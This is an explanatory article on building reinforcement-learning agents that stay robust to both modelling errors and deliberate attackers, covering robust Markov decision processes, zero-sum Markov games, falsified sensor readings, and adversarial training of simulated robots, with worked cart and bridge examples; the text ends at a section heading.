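# Agents that must stay safe against both an uncertain world and deliberate attackers

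## Two kinds of error and how each is modelled

In artificial intelligence and control engineering, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal. Examples include a warehouse robot, a program that plays Go, and a language model that reads a user's email and books flights. An agent is robust if it still does its job when conditions differ from those its designers assumed.

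The conditions an agent meets in use can differ from those it was trained in for two reasons. First, its designers may have modelled the world incorrectly. For example, the real floor may have less grip than the simulated one, or customers may order in a pattern that past records did not show. Researchers call a difference between training conditions and conditions of use a distribution shift, and it can happen without anyone intending it. Second, someone may deliberately look for ways to make the agent fail. Research has mostly treated these as separate problems, with separate definitions and guarantees, although many systems face both.

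Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), drew the distinction in his popular book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, later revised). He pictured the scientist as fighting disorder and asked which of two devils the scientist faced. The Manichaean devil is an ordinary opponent who wants to win. He keeps his policy secret, and if we start to discover it, "he will change it in order to keep us in the dark". The Augustinian devil is only the measure of our own weakness. Understanding him may take all our resources, but once we have done so, he does not change to confuse us again.

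Wiener put nature on the Augustinian side. A physicist can take years over an experiment without fearing that nature will see through the method and change its laws, so the physicist's best moments decide how the work turns out, whereas a chess player's worst moments decide the game. The difference depends on whether the source of harm adapts to the defence, and has little to do with severity. A flood can do more damage than a burglar, but floods do not adapt to a barrier, while a burglar who meets a better lock may well try the window.

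### The Markov decision process

The usual models of both problems start from the Markov decision process, the standard description of a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. An example is a cart that carries parcels from a store to a loading bay. The *state* s is whatever matters for what happens next, which here is whether the cart is at the store, in the corridor, at the bay or stuck. The *action* a is the agent's choice, which at the store is between the ramp and the corridor. The *transition probability* p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that s′ comes next after action a in state s. In this example, the ramp takes the cart to the bay in one step with probability 0.9 and leaves it stuck with probability 0.1, while the corridor always works but takes two steps. The *reward* r is a number that scores each step, say 10 for reaching the bay and 0 for anything else. A *policy*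 π is the agent's rule for picking an action from what it observes.

The *value* of a policy in a state is the total reward to expect from there on, with each later step counted at a discount γ between 0 and 1:

V^π(s) = E( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … )

With γ = 0.8, the ramp is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the corridor 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the best policy takes the ramp. For larger problems the best value in every state solves the Bellman equation:

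V(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′ | s, a) ( r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) )

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The best value now is the highest achievable total of immediate reward and expected discounted value of the next state. A computer can start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the values converge.

The choice of the ramp depends on the 0.9 chance of a clean run, which is an estimate from a limited number of trips. An agent's nominal model is the single description of the world on which it trains or plans. If the true chance of a clean run up the ramp is 0.75, the policy that is best under the nominal model is the wrong one, and the calculation does not reveal the error.

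### Nature as the opponent

The idea of treating nature as an opponent goes back at least to the 1940s, when the statistician Abraham Wald proposed judging a statistical procedure by its largest expected loss over all possible states of the world. A strategy in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, can be judged the same way. John Milnor later compared this rule with several rivals in his essay "Games Against Nature" and worked out which axioms each satisfies. The approach is useful even if nature is not hostile, because a procedure with a tolerable worst case does at least that well in every other case.

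The robust Markov decision process carries the idea over to series of decisions. Iyengar (2005), in *Robust Dynamic Programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, are the standard references. Both articles had forerunners: a technical report, Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* (2002), and a short conference paper, Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. The designer replaces the one set of transition probabilities P by an uncertainty set 𝒫, a collection of world models around the nominal one, and looks for the policy with the best worst case:

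max over π of ( min over P in 𝒫 of V^π_P(s) )

The set is often defined using total-variation distance. For two probability distributions p and q over next states, this distance is half the sum of |p(s′) − q(s′)|, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. The set of radius ρ contains every distribution within distance ρ of the nominal one. The worst of these is easy to find by moving probability ρ from the best outcomes to the worst. For the cart, suppose the ramp is new and its set has a radius of 0.15, while years of records let the designer treat the corridor as exactly known. In the worst case the ramp succeeds with probability 0.75 and is worth 7.5. The corridor is still worth 8, so the robust policy takes the corridor, as it does whenever the ramp's radius is above 0.1.

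The radius can naturally differ between actions. Iyengar builds the sets from statistical confidence regions, whose size depends on how often the data contain a given action in a given state. He defines these regions using relative entropy, another measure of how much two distributions differ, and derives a looser approximation based on total variation.

The robust version of the Bellman equation puts a minimum inside the maximum:

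V(s) = maxₐ min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) ( r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) )

Here 𝒫(s, a) is the set of next-state distributions for one state and one action. The equation gives the true worst case only under rectangularity, the assumption that nature can choose the worst distribution for each state and action independently of its choices elsewhere. Without this assumption, we could not compute the worst case one step at a time.

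Iyengar illustrates how odd the assumption can be with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are blue or green in an unknown split. Someone draws a ball, says first whether it is green, and later names its colour. The chance of red is 1/3 whatever the split. A rectangular set, though, allows a different urn for each announcement. If all 60 unknown balls are green, the chance of "not green" falls to 1/3. If all 60 are then blue, the chance of red among the balls that are not green is also 1/3. Multiplying the two gives a 1/9 chance of red, which no urn with these contents could produce. A planner who relies on that figure will sacrifice performance to guard against an impossible case.

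A similar difficulty is that a rectangular nature may change its choice each time the agent returns to the same state. Iyengar thinks this is reasonable for road traffic, where delays can change before a driver returns to a junction, but less so for a data network, where packets return much faster than conditions change. Nilim and El Ghaoui would have preferred a nature that fixes its probabilities once, but that problem appeared hard to solve over a finite number of steps. They instead solved the version in which nature can change them, which is at least as pessimistic. With discounting, the gap between the two versions shrinks to zero as the horizon grows. Iyengar proves that the two versions give the same value for a policy that uses the same rule at every step. This result covers repeated visits to one state, so it doesn't help with the urn, where the difficulty is a link between different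 states.

Iyengar tested how much performance a robust policy gives up, using randomly generated problems in which the agent must decide when to stop a process and collect a reward. With sets drawn at 95 per cent confidence, the robust policy lost about 15 per cent of its performance on the nominal model, but its worst-case result was more than two and a half times that of the ordinary policy. The two policies differed in only a few states. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is thin. He reports three simulation runs, which he calls preliminary, and measures the worst case within the same sets for which he designed the policy.

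### An opponent who is really there

Lloyd Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) introduced the model for a real adversary. Computer scientists now usually call it a Markov game, or a zero-sum Markov game when the two players' interests are directly opposed. In each state s, the agent chooses an action a and the opponent simultaneously chooses an action b. The pair determines the probabilities of the next state and the reward r(s, a, b), which the agent gains and the opponent loses. Littman's *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (1994) explained that machine learning needed this model because an ordinary Markov decision process can treat any other agent only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour.

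Shapley proved that every such game with discounting has a value, an amount that the agent can secure whatever the opponent does and that the opponent can hold the agent down to. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, restate the result in modern form. The values of the states are the only solution of

V(s) = val ( r(s, a, b) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′) )

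where "val" stands for the value of the one-step game with a table of payoffs, one entry for each pair a, b. Both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state. If the opponent has just one available action, the formula collapses into the ordinary Bellman equation.

This closely resembles the robust Bellman equation, but "val" allows both players to choose at random, which matters a good deal. Suppose a saboteur can block one of the cart's two routes on each trip and must commit before seeing which way the cart goes. A blocked route is worth 0, an open ramp 9 and an open corridor 8. Any fixed choice of route earns the cart 0 if the saboteur knows it. If the cart instead takes the ramp with probability 8/17 and the corridor with probability 9/17, its expected value is 72/17, or about 4.2, whichever route the saboteur blocks, even if the saboteur knows these odds. Wiener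 similarly likened the Manichaean devil to a poker player who bluffs.

Iyengar proves that a deterministic policy is good enough against a rectangular nature, so randomising gains nothing. Nature chooses a worst-case distribution for every action in advance, so each action faces its own worst case however the agent picked it. An attacker who must guess the cart's route is weaker than nature, but one who can watch the cart set off and then block its route is just as strong, and the value of the trip drops from 4.2 to 0.

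So a claim of safety against attack needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can see, change and know. The cart example shows how much can depend on one detail of that model, in this case when the saboteur looks. Data can help set the size of nature's uncertainty set, but they help much less with a threat model, which rests mainly on an argument about access: who can reach the ramp, who can read the policy, and how many attempts they get.

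The two models can share the same mathematics. Wang and Zou (2021) point out in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* that a robust Markov decision process is equivalent to a zero-sum game between the agent and nature. They add that this equivalence inspired methods for training an agent against an adversary that disturbs its transitions. This adversary may represent nature or an attacker, and the training procedure alone does not determine which. Some researchers also combine the models in robust Markov games, where the agent faces a strategic opponent and is also uncertain about the transition probabilities.

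### Where a disturbance enters

A threat model also has to specify which of four parts of the decision process the attacker can affect. Accidents can happen in each of these parts too.

| Place | Accident | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A dirty camera makes a wet ramp look dry | Someone covers the moisture sensor |
| Action | A worn wheel turns the cart less than commanded | An intruder alters commands on the radio link |
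| Transition | The ramp has less grip than the simulated ramp | Someone pours oil on the ramp |
| Reward | A scanner miscounts deliveries during training | Someone feeds false delivery records into training |

A defence against errors in one place sometimes covers errors in another. If, with probability at most R, a fault replaces the commanded action with a different one, the next state follows a mixture with weight at least 1 − R on the distribution the agent expected and the rest on some other distribution. Wang and Zou use a set of such mixtures and note that it lies inside the total-variation set of radius R. A policy that is robust to transition errors of that size is therefore robust to the fault, provided the fault does not also change the rewards.

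Falsified observations are harder to model as transition errors. The world still behaves as the nominal model predicts, but the policy receives the wrong state and may choose, with probability 1, an action that is disastrous in the true state. An uncertainty set with a small radius around the nominal transition probabilities does not cover this case, and researchers have given it its own formal model. Corrupted rewards do harm mainly during learning, because a trained policy normally does not use rewards to choose actions.

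### What a guarantee covers

Robustness guarantees for either problem take the same form. For a policy π and an uncertainty set 𝒫,

V^π_P(s) ≥ L(s) for every P in 𝒫

where L(s) is the policy's worst-case value. The guarantee is a lower bound on performance. In most of the set the policy will do better, perhaps much better. Outside the set the inequality makes no claim at all, not even that performance falls off gradually. The ramp has a guaranteed value of 7.5 at radius 0.15. If the true chance of success is 0.6, its value is 6, and no theorem has failed.

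When the set comes from data, the guarantee also depends on the set containing the true parameters. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) uses past observations to derive a region that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent, and then finds the policy with the best worst-case performance over that region. This is reasonable if the world keeps behaving as it did when the observations were made, but the 95 per cent probability does not cover an attacker who is absent from those observations and may read them before choosing what to do.

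Defining a set of possible environments is also easier than learning to cope with all of them. A set defined by total variation can include environments that send the agent to states that never occur in training. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* that, because of this, an agent that can practise only in its training environment cannot, in general, learn a robust policy efficiently. On some problems, its shortfall keeps growing in proportion to the number of practice rounds. They show that efficient learning is possible if the best worst-case value is zero in some state, which is true of some problems with a state of outright failure.

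The cart example shows that a policy with a guarantee against nature can still be vulnerable to an attacker. The cart's robust policy always takes the corridor, with a guaranteed value of 8, because the designer treated the corridor as exactly known. A saboteur who learns this can block the corridor and reduce the value to 0. The random policy guarantees 4.2 against the saboteur. If nobody interferes and the ramp is as slippery as its uncertainty set allows, that policy is worth about 7.8, slightly less than the corridor's 8.

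## A worked example with a faulty model and a falsified sensor

The cart's random route protected it from the saboteur, with little loss of performance when only nature interfered. But preparing for one threat, even the more serious one, can leave an agent exposed to the other. The following invented example, with a single decision, shows how this can happen in both directions.

### The bridge

A delivery vehicle comes to a bridge that is equally likely to be dry or icy. The vehicle gets a reward of 10 for crossing safely, 0 if it falls, and 5 for taking a detour in any weather. Under the nominal model, the chance of falling is 0.1 when the bridge is dry and 0.8 when it is icy, so the expected reward for crossing is 9 on a dry bridge and 2 on an icy one. The vehicle can tell the difference only from a sensor, which reads "dry" or "icy" and is always right if nobody interferes.

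Either chance of falling may be up to 0.2 higher than in the model, perhaps because the tyres are more worn than the designer assumed. In the worst case, crossing is worth 7 when the bridge is dry and 0 when it is icy. The attacker sees the bridge's true state, knows the vehicle's policy and decides what the sensor shows, but cannot change the bridge itself.

The obvious policy is to follow the sensor, crossing on "dry" and taking the detour on "icy". Its average payoff is:

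- ½ × 9 + ½ × 5 = 7 under the nominal model
- ½ × 7 + ½ × 5 = 6 with nature at its worst
- ½ × 5 + ½ × 2 = 3.5 under attack, because the attacker reverses the readings, so the vehicle avoids dry bridges and drives onto icy ones
- ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5 with both

The vehicle could also ignore the sensor and always do the same thing.

| Policy | Nominal model | Nature only | Attacker only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
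| Follow the sensor | 7 | 6 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Always cross | 5.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Always detour | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A designer who considers only model error will follow the sensor, with a guarantee of 6. Under attack, that policy earns 3.5, less than the detour would have earned. A designer who considers only the attacker will always cross, with a guarantee of 5.5, since false readings can't hurt a vehicle that ignores them. But this vehicle also drives onto every icy bridge, and it earns 3.5 if the model is wrong. The best policy against both is to always take the detour. It comes second in each separate analysis, so a designer who ran both and chose between the winners would miss it.

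### Choosing at random

Randomising helped the cart against its saboteur, but it does not help the vehicle. Suppose the attacker makes the sensor show "dry" on every trip. The reading then carries no information, so the vehicle crosses with the same probability x whether or not there is ice. Its average payoff is 5.5x + 5(1 − x) under the nominal model, which is at most 5.5, and 3.5x + 5(1 − x) with nature at its worst, which is at most 5. So no policy, random or not, can guarantee more than the table's best figures of 5.5 against the attacker and 5 against both. Against nature alone, the reading is true and each reading has one action with the better worst case, so mixing in the other action only lowers the guarantee.

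Randomising helps against some falsified sensors. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-state problem in which the attacker can make the ordinary best policy choose wrongly in every state and earn nothing. A policy that acts at random still earns something, because its actions don't depend on what it observes. The paper also uses a small problem of this kind to prove that there may be no policy that is best in every state, which cannot happen in an ordinary Markov decision process.

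### What protection costs

On a day when nothing is wrong, the ordinary policy earns 7 and the policy that is safe against both threats earns 5. The policy that protects only against nature also earns 7, because following the sensor is also the best policy under the nominal model. The policy that protects only against the attacker earns 5.5.

Whether the detour is worth taking depends on how often attacks happen. If the bridge is as slippery as it can naturally get and an attacker interferes on a fraction q of trips, following the sensor earns 6 − 3.5q on average, which beats the detour as long as q is below 2/7, or about 29 per cent. I would not rely on this figure in practice, though, because an attacker who learns that the vehicle follows its sensor has a reason to attack more often.

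How much reward an agent gives up for protection also depends on how much the safe alternative earns. In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested an agent that crosses a ten-by-ten grid with patches of lava, where an attacker can interfere only in two corner regions. The ordinary best route passes through one of these regions and earns a total reward of 3 without interference. Falsified readings reduced the total to −100, and altered actions reduced it to −160. A policy computed with the attacker in mind goes between the two regions and still earns 3 under the strongest attack, so in this case the agent gives up no reward for protection.

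Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, start from a theoretical result that an agent can be protected against falsified readings without losing performance, provided that no permitted falsification changes which action is best. The bridge attacker violates this condition. Even when the condition holds, training may not find a policy that achieves this. On four simulated robots, training against the strongest falsifier cut the return earned when there was no attack by 32 to 72 per cent. Li, Lv and colleagues attribute this drop to learning that gets stuck on safe but mediocre policies.

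### Why the guarantees do not transfer

Uncertainty in the model affects the transition probabilities, while the attacker changes the reading the agent acts on. Zhang and colleagues write the false reading as ν(s), chosen from a set of permitted readings. The agent then acts according to π(a | ν(s)), but the next state still depends on the true state s. The vehicle's guarantee of 6 is a minimum over transition probabilities that assumes every reading is correct, so it doesn't limit the harm a false reading can cause.

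The false reading and the model error also take effect at different times. McMahan and colleagues divide each step into four moments: the world enters a state, the agent receives an observation, the world receives the agent's action, and the agent receives a reward. A false reading comes before the agent's choice and can make it choose the wrong action. An error in the transition probabilities takes effect after the choice, so even a well-informed choice can turn out badly.

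Timing can change a guarantee even when the uncertainty set stays the same. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one unknown number governs the results of two actions. If nature sets the number after seeing the action, it picks 0.1 against one action and 0.9 against the other, and the agent can secure only 30. If nature must set the number first, its best choice is 0.5, and the agent secures 150 by choosing between the actions at random. As McMahan and colleagues point out, an attacker who sees the action before interfering, like the saboteur who watches the cart set off, removes that benefit.

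An attacker can also react to the defence. Suppose the designer learns that the attacker always reverses the readings, and so reverses the vehicle's rule to cross on "icy" and take the detour on "dry". Against that attacker the new rule earns 7, but if the attacker then leaves the sensor alone, the payoff drops to 3.5. McMahan and colleagues warn that an attacker might even lie about its method to lure a designer into such a policy, so they judge a defence by the attacker's best reply to it. Uncertainty about nature doesn't create this problem on the bridge, because raising both chances of falling is the worst case for every policy.

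False readings also make planning harder because the agent no longer knows which state it is in. McMahan and colleagues show that finding even a nearly optimal defence is then NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the problem's size. They can efficiently compute the best defence for problems with a fixed number of steps if the agent sees the true state and the attacker interferes only elsewhere.

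Iyengar showed that, for a policy with one fixed rule, a changing nature is no worse than a fixed one. This result also fails when the agent sees only part of the state, because such an agent generally needs to remember past observations, and nature can exploit this. Bovy and colleagues give an example in which the guarantee is 66⅔ with fixed probabilities and 65½ with changing ones. The gap is small, but because of it a designer has to decide whether a drone faces a fixed uncertainty, such as a dented blade that causes the same drift all day, or a changing one, such as wind.

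### Steady behaviour and bad outcomes

A common defence against false readings is to make the policy smooth, so that it acts in much the same way on similar observations. Zhang and colleagues prove that the most an attacker can take from any state's value is at most

α × max D_TV( π(· | s), π(· | ŝ) )

D_TV is the total-variation distance between the agent's action probabilities at the true state s and at a permitted reading ŝ, and the maximum is over all pairs of s and ŝ. The constant α is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest possible absolute reward. With a discount of 0.99, α is nearly 20,000 times that reward, so the bound is very loose unless the action probabilities hardly change between s and ŝ. The bound is more useful as a reason to train for smoothness than as an estimate of losses.

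*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) contains a similar theorem for policies whose action probabilities change at most in proportion to the change in state. The theorem does not assume that transitions or rewards are smooth, so it applies widely. However, it compares a policy acting on true readings with the same policy acting on perturbed readings, in one fixed world. It does not cover a change in the world itself, and the paper leaves changed transition probabilities to future work.

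Always crossing is as smooth as a policy can be, because its action never depends on the sensor reading. The distance in the bound is therefore zero, and the policy loses nothing to the attacker. But it loses 2 points to nature, while the policy that follows the sensor loses only 1. Li and colleagues make the general point that when the dynamics change, the agent decides before the disturbance arrives, so smoothness over states does not guarantee protection. On the bridge, smoothness does harm because the vehicle has to react to its sensor to stay off the ice. Experiments are needed to find out how far this applies to trained agents, such as Atari players that have learned to resist altered pixels.

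### When a guarantee does carry over

A guarantee against one disturbance also covers another, deliberate or not, if the set of effects it allows for includes every effect the other can have. Suppose someone pours water on the bridge and can raise each chance of falling by at most 0.2. The vehicle that follows its sensor still has its guarantee of 6, even if this person knows the policy and watches the vehicle approach, because 6 is the minimum over all such increases.

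*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) proved a result of this kind for altered actions. In its first model, an adversary takes over with probability α and chooses the worst action. The transition probabilities then become a mixture like those in Wang and Zou's set, and the rewards mix in the same way. The best policy against the takeover is also best for a robust Markov decision process whose uncertainty sets consist of these mixtures. Because these sets include the rewards, the result also covers a fault that changes the rewards, which Wang and Zou's set does not.

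Changes to the true next state work similarly. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (2022) treats a bounded shift in the next state as one more unknown parameter of the dynamics. *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization* (2021) does the reverse, treating changed dynamics as a shift in the next state. It trains on the worst value among states close to the expected one, so it protects against changed dynamics only as far as they move the next state a short distance. In both papers, disturbing the state means changing the real state, whereas a false sensor reading leaves the vehicle where it is.

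A wide enough set can also cover false readings. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) notes that false readings can be interpreted as a change in the dynamics the agent perceives, although the true dynamics stay the same. For the bridge, this means treating the reading as the state. A "dry" reading normally goes with a 0.1 chance of falling, but under attack it may come from an icy bridge, where the chance is 0.8, or 1 in the worst case. The designer would have to allow the chance of falling to increase by 0.9 instead of 0.2. The robust policy for that set is to always take the detour, and its guarantee of 5 holds in every column of the table.

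Such a set can be too cautious. Against the attacker alone, an increase of 0.7 is enough, but crossing is then worth only 2 in the worst case on either reading, so the robust policy again takes the detour and earns 5. Always crossing would have guaranteed 5.5. The robust policy earns half a point less because the set is defined separately for each reading, as in Iyengar's urn example, and so allows a world in which both readings always mean ice. The attacker can't cause this, since half the bridges are dry whatever the sensor shows.

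In *Continuous-Time Fitted Value Iteration for Robust Policies*, Lutter, Belousov and colleagues (2021) raise this objection for robots. They consider separate adversaries for the state, action, observation and physical parameters, and note that a single adversary with a large enough set could replace all four. They reject that option because it ignores the structure of the errors and makes the policy too conservative. Instead, they give each adversary its own limits and combine the adversaries where necessary. The last column of the table shows the result of this approach for one decision, but the joint worst case is much harder to compute over many steps.

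## Simulated robots and Go programs trained against an opponent

A designer can work out the worst case on the bridge by hand, but a walking robot has too many states for that. A common approach is to train a second policy, the opponent, to search for the worst case by trial and error. The opponent gains whatever reward the agent loses. Whether the opponent stands for nature or for an attacker, the agent practises only against disturbances that the opponent can produce and happens to find.

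### Pushing a robot to imitate modelling errors

The approach comes from robust control, the design of controllers for machines that engineers can model only roughly. One version, H-infinity control, treats errors in the model or its inputs as an opponent's moves in a zero-sum game. In 2005 Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya brought this game into reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Their method has an actor that controls the machine, a disturber that interferes with it, and a critic that estimates future reward.

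Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) extended the idea to larger neural networks in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They observed that a modelling error affects a robot much as an extra force would. For instance, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the effect is like an additional force at the robot's feet opposing its motion. Nobody can list every physical quantity that a simulator might get wrong, so they trained an opponent to push the robot instead.

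Training alternates between two phases. First the agent practises against an opponent whose policy is fixed. Then the agent's policy is fixed while the opponent practises, receiving the agent's reward times −1. The cycle repeats 100 times for the simplest robot and 500 times for the others. If the opponent never changed, the agent could learn to cope only with that opponent's particular pushes. The designer controls how cautious the agent becomes by limiting the opponent's force. A limit of zero gives ordinary training, and raising the limit makes the agent practise on an increasingly bad subset of the possible outcomes.

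Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each of five simulated robots, from different random starting points, with and without an opponent. The table gives the average reward of the best policy of each kind when nothing disturbs the robot.

| Robot | Where the opponent pushes | Ordinary training | Trained against the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum on a cart | Centre of the pendulum | 1000 | 1000 |
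| Half-cheetah (a torso on two legs) | Torso and both feet | 5093 | 5444 |
| Swimmer | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| One-legged hopper | Foot | 3614 | 3590 |
| Two-legged walker | Both feet | 5418 | 5854 |

Practising against an opponent raised the half-cheetah's reward by 7 per cent and the walker's by 8 per cent, and lowered the swimmer's and the hopper's by about 1 per cent. Protection therefore reduced reward very little, if at all, unlike the training against falsified readings that Li and colleagues studied.

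The main test was how well the policies worked when the model used in training was wrong. During training, the torso had a fixed mass of 3.53 for the hopper and the walker and 6.36 for the half-cheetah. Pinto and colleagues then changed the mass, the friction, or both. As these values moved away from those used in training, the policies trained against an opponent kept more of their reward than those trained without one. When mass and friction both changed, this held for most combinations on the hopper and the half-cheetah.

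This is good evidence that the method helps against modelling errors, but it isn't a guarantee. A heavier torso amounts to an extra force on the torso, but the hopper's and walker's opponents could push only on the feet. The test conditions were therefore outside the set of disturbances used in training, so the argument that the vehicle was safe from someone pouring water on the bridge does not apply here. The robots still coped, perhaps because a gait that survives a kicked foot is also more robust in other ways.

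The same paper also tests the finished policies against newly trained opponents, and they again did better than ordinary policies. But the new opponents pushed in the same places as the old ones, and Pinto and colleagues attribute the result to practice against similar opponents.

The opponents learned when to push. When the cart is moving fast with its pendulum upright, the opponent pushes the pendulum in the direction of travel, so the cart has to go even faster to stay underneath and may run out of track. Pushing the other way would be less effective, because the cart could slow down. Wind and worn joints aren't timed this way, so in this respect the opponent is harsher than the real-world disturbances it stands for.

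The action-robust training of Tessler and colleagues is closely related, but its opponent interferes with the robot's commands instead of its body. Besides the takeover model described earlier, it has a second model in which the opponent adds a disturbance to every action. Disturbed commands can also imitate a change of mass, because a heavier robot moves less in response to the same command.

### Calculating the worst case instead of learning it

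In a small problem, an agent can do without a learned opponent. The robust Q-learning of Wang and Zou keeps a table with an estimated value Q(s, a) for every state and action. After each step to a new state s′, it moves the entry for the last state and action towards

r + γ [ (1 − R) V(s′) + R min V ]

where V(s′) is the best value available in s′ and min V is the lowest value of any state. In effect, the agent assumes that with probability R it will land in the worst place there is. Wang and Zou prove that, with suitable step sizes, the table converges to the best worst-case values, and that this takes no longer than ordinary Q-learning up to a constant factor. No such theorem covered the training of robots against learned opponents.

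They compared the two approaches on Taxi, a small grid game in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. For the method of Pinto and colleagues, they let the opponent choose the taxi's next state, and the choice took effect with probability R. Robust Q-learning earned more reward and varied less between runs. However, with a fixed probability, the test sent the taxi to the state with the lowest value, which is exactly what the formula above assumes. The formula also needs the minimum value over all states, which is easy to find in a table but much harder to find for a robot with continuous joint angles.

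### Why an opponent can be too strong

A reinforcement learner improves by comparing the rewards from different actions. If the opponent can knock the robot over no matter what the robot does, every action gets the same reward and the robot cannot learn. Pinto and colleagues warned that very large forces make learning unstable.

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that a simulated walker facing an unrestrained opponent spends much of its training with its torso low and its speed near zero, so it gets little practice at walking. They also point to a 2020 finding by Kaiqing Zhang, Bin Hu and Tamer Başar that alternating training can be unstable even in linear-quadratic problems, which are among the simplest in control theory.

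Training against an opponent can also distort estimates of future reward. Many current methods train two critics to estimate this reward and use the lower estimate to avoid optimism. An opponent makes the critics disagree more, so the lower estimate becomes consistently too low. Wu and colleagues add a penalty for large disagreements between the critics.

To restrain the opponent, they set its reward to

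−( r + risk(s) )

where r is the agent's reward and risk(s) grows as, for example, the torso sinks below a safe height. The opponent now loses reward while the robot is in danger, so it eases off and lets the robot recover. On the walker, this gave higher and steadier returns than an opponent that ignored risk, whereas an opponent that attacked harder in risky states badly disrupted training. Wu and colleagues then froze the finished agents and trained new opponents against them. The walker scored about 300 with both changes and 258 with the 2017 method. With standard deviations of around 50 over five runs, that is an encouraging difference but hardly a decisive one.

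A more general answer appeared in January 2026. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot on a narrow bridge. If there is another route, strong attacks near the bridge usefully teach the robot to avoid it. If the robot has to cross, the same attacks make the task impossible. A single fixed strength can't suit both situations, so they limit the harm an attack may do, state by state:

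Q_attacked(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α ( Q_nominal(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a) )

Each Q is the value of taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible under the named conditions. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gap between the worst case and the nominal case that the agent must still be able to gain.

In the cart example from the first section, the ramp is worth 9 under the nominal model and 7.5 in the worst case, while the corridor is always worth 8. With α = 0.6, the opponent can reduce the ramp's value only to 7.5 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 8.4, so the cart keeps using the ramp. It switches to the corridor only if α is below 1/3. The method gives up part of the worst-case guarantee so that the agent can still learn the task. At α = 0.6, the cart's worst case is 7.5, although the corridor would have guaranteed 8.

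For a robot, nobody knows these values, so a neural network estimates the return to expect at each strength of attack. The attacker then mostly uses strengths that leave the agent its share. Schott and colleagues tested this on the half-cheetah with falsified observations. Agents trained at one fixed strength did well at that strength and poorly at much weaker or stronger ones. Agents trained at random strengths coped with a wider range, but the agent trained with α = 0.6 beat them at every strength tested and without an attack. These results come from one robot and three training runs per setting. The experiments did not include changed physics, so we don't know whether the method helps with the modelling errors that Pinto and colleagues designed theirs to handle.

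### Disturbances that persist

Most opponents of this kind may change their disturbance completely from one step to the next. A real gust that blows from the north-west will probably still blow from there a moment later. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, add a limit on change. If pₜ is the disturbance to an observation or an action at step t, they require

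‖pₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ ≤ ε̄

The first limit is the usual one, which caps the size of each disturbance at ε. The second caps the difference between each disturbance and the one before at ε̄, which was a fifth of ε in most of the experiments. Once ε̄ reaches 2ε, the second limit has no effect, because two disturbances of size ε can't differ by more than 2ε.

Disturbances that are correlated over time fall between random noise and an unrestricted attacker. Independent random pushes partly cancel out, while a steady push to one side can topple a robot that would have survived pushes from alternating sides. The opponent still chooses the direction to do the most harm, but it can't reverse that direction at will.

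Any sequence that satisfies both limits also satisfies the first one alone, so an ideal attacker without the link should do at least as much harm as one with it. Yet when Liang and colleagues attacked a leading defence, a tight link made the attack stronger, and the attack weakened as they relaxed the link. This is probably because a trained attacker has to find its strategy, and it finds a steady push more easily when it has fewer options to search. If so, earlier tests with unlinked attackers missed more harmful attacks that those attackers could have used, and made the defended robots look safer than they were.

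Their own training method, GRAD, keeps every policy it has produced instead of only the latest pair. It works as follows:

1. Play each stored agent against each stored opponent and record the results in a table.
2. Treat the table as a zero-sum game and find the best random mixture for each side.
3. Train a new agent against the opponents' mixture and add it to the agents.
4. Train a new opponent against the agents' mixture, add it to the opponents, and start again.

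A new agent that forgets how to handle an old opponent therefore gets less reward. Liang and colleagues prove that, for problems with a fixed number of steps and a finite list of actions, the process approaches an equilibrium in which neither side can gain much by changing its strategy. The theorem doesn't cover their robots, which have continuous actions. In the experiments, new attackers trained from scratch did less harm to the GRAD agents than to the alternatives. With linked falsification of observations, the GRAD agents got on average 45 per cent more reward than the strongest competitor.

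The GRAD agents also did better when a random action replaced the intended one up to a fifth of the time, although their training had not included this. So training against a deliberate opponent can help agents handle accidents too. The drawback is the amount of computation, since the method may need many rounds and each one requires training two new policies.

### Winning by falling over

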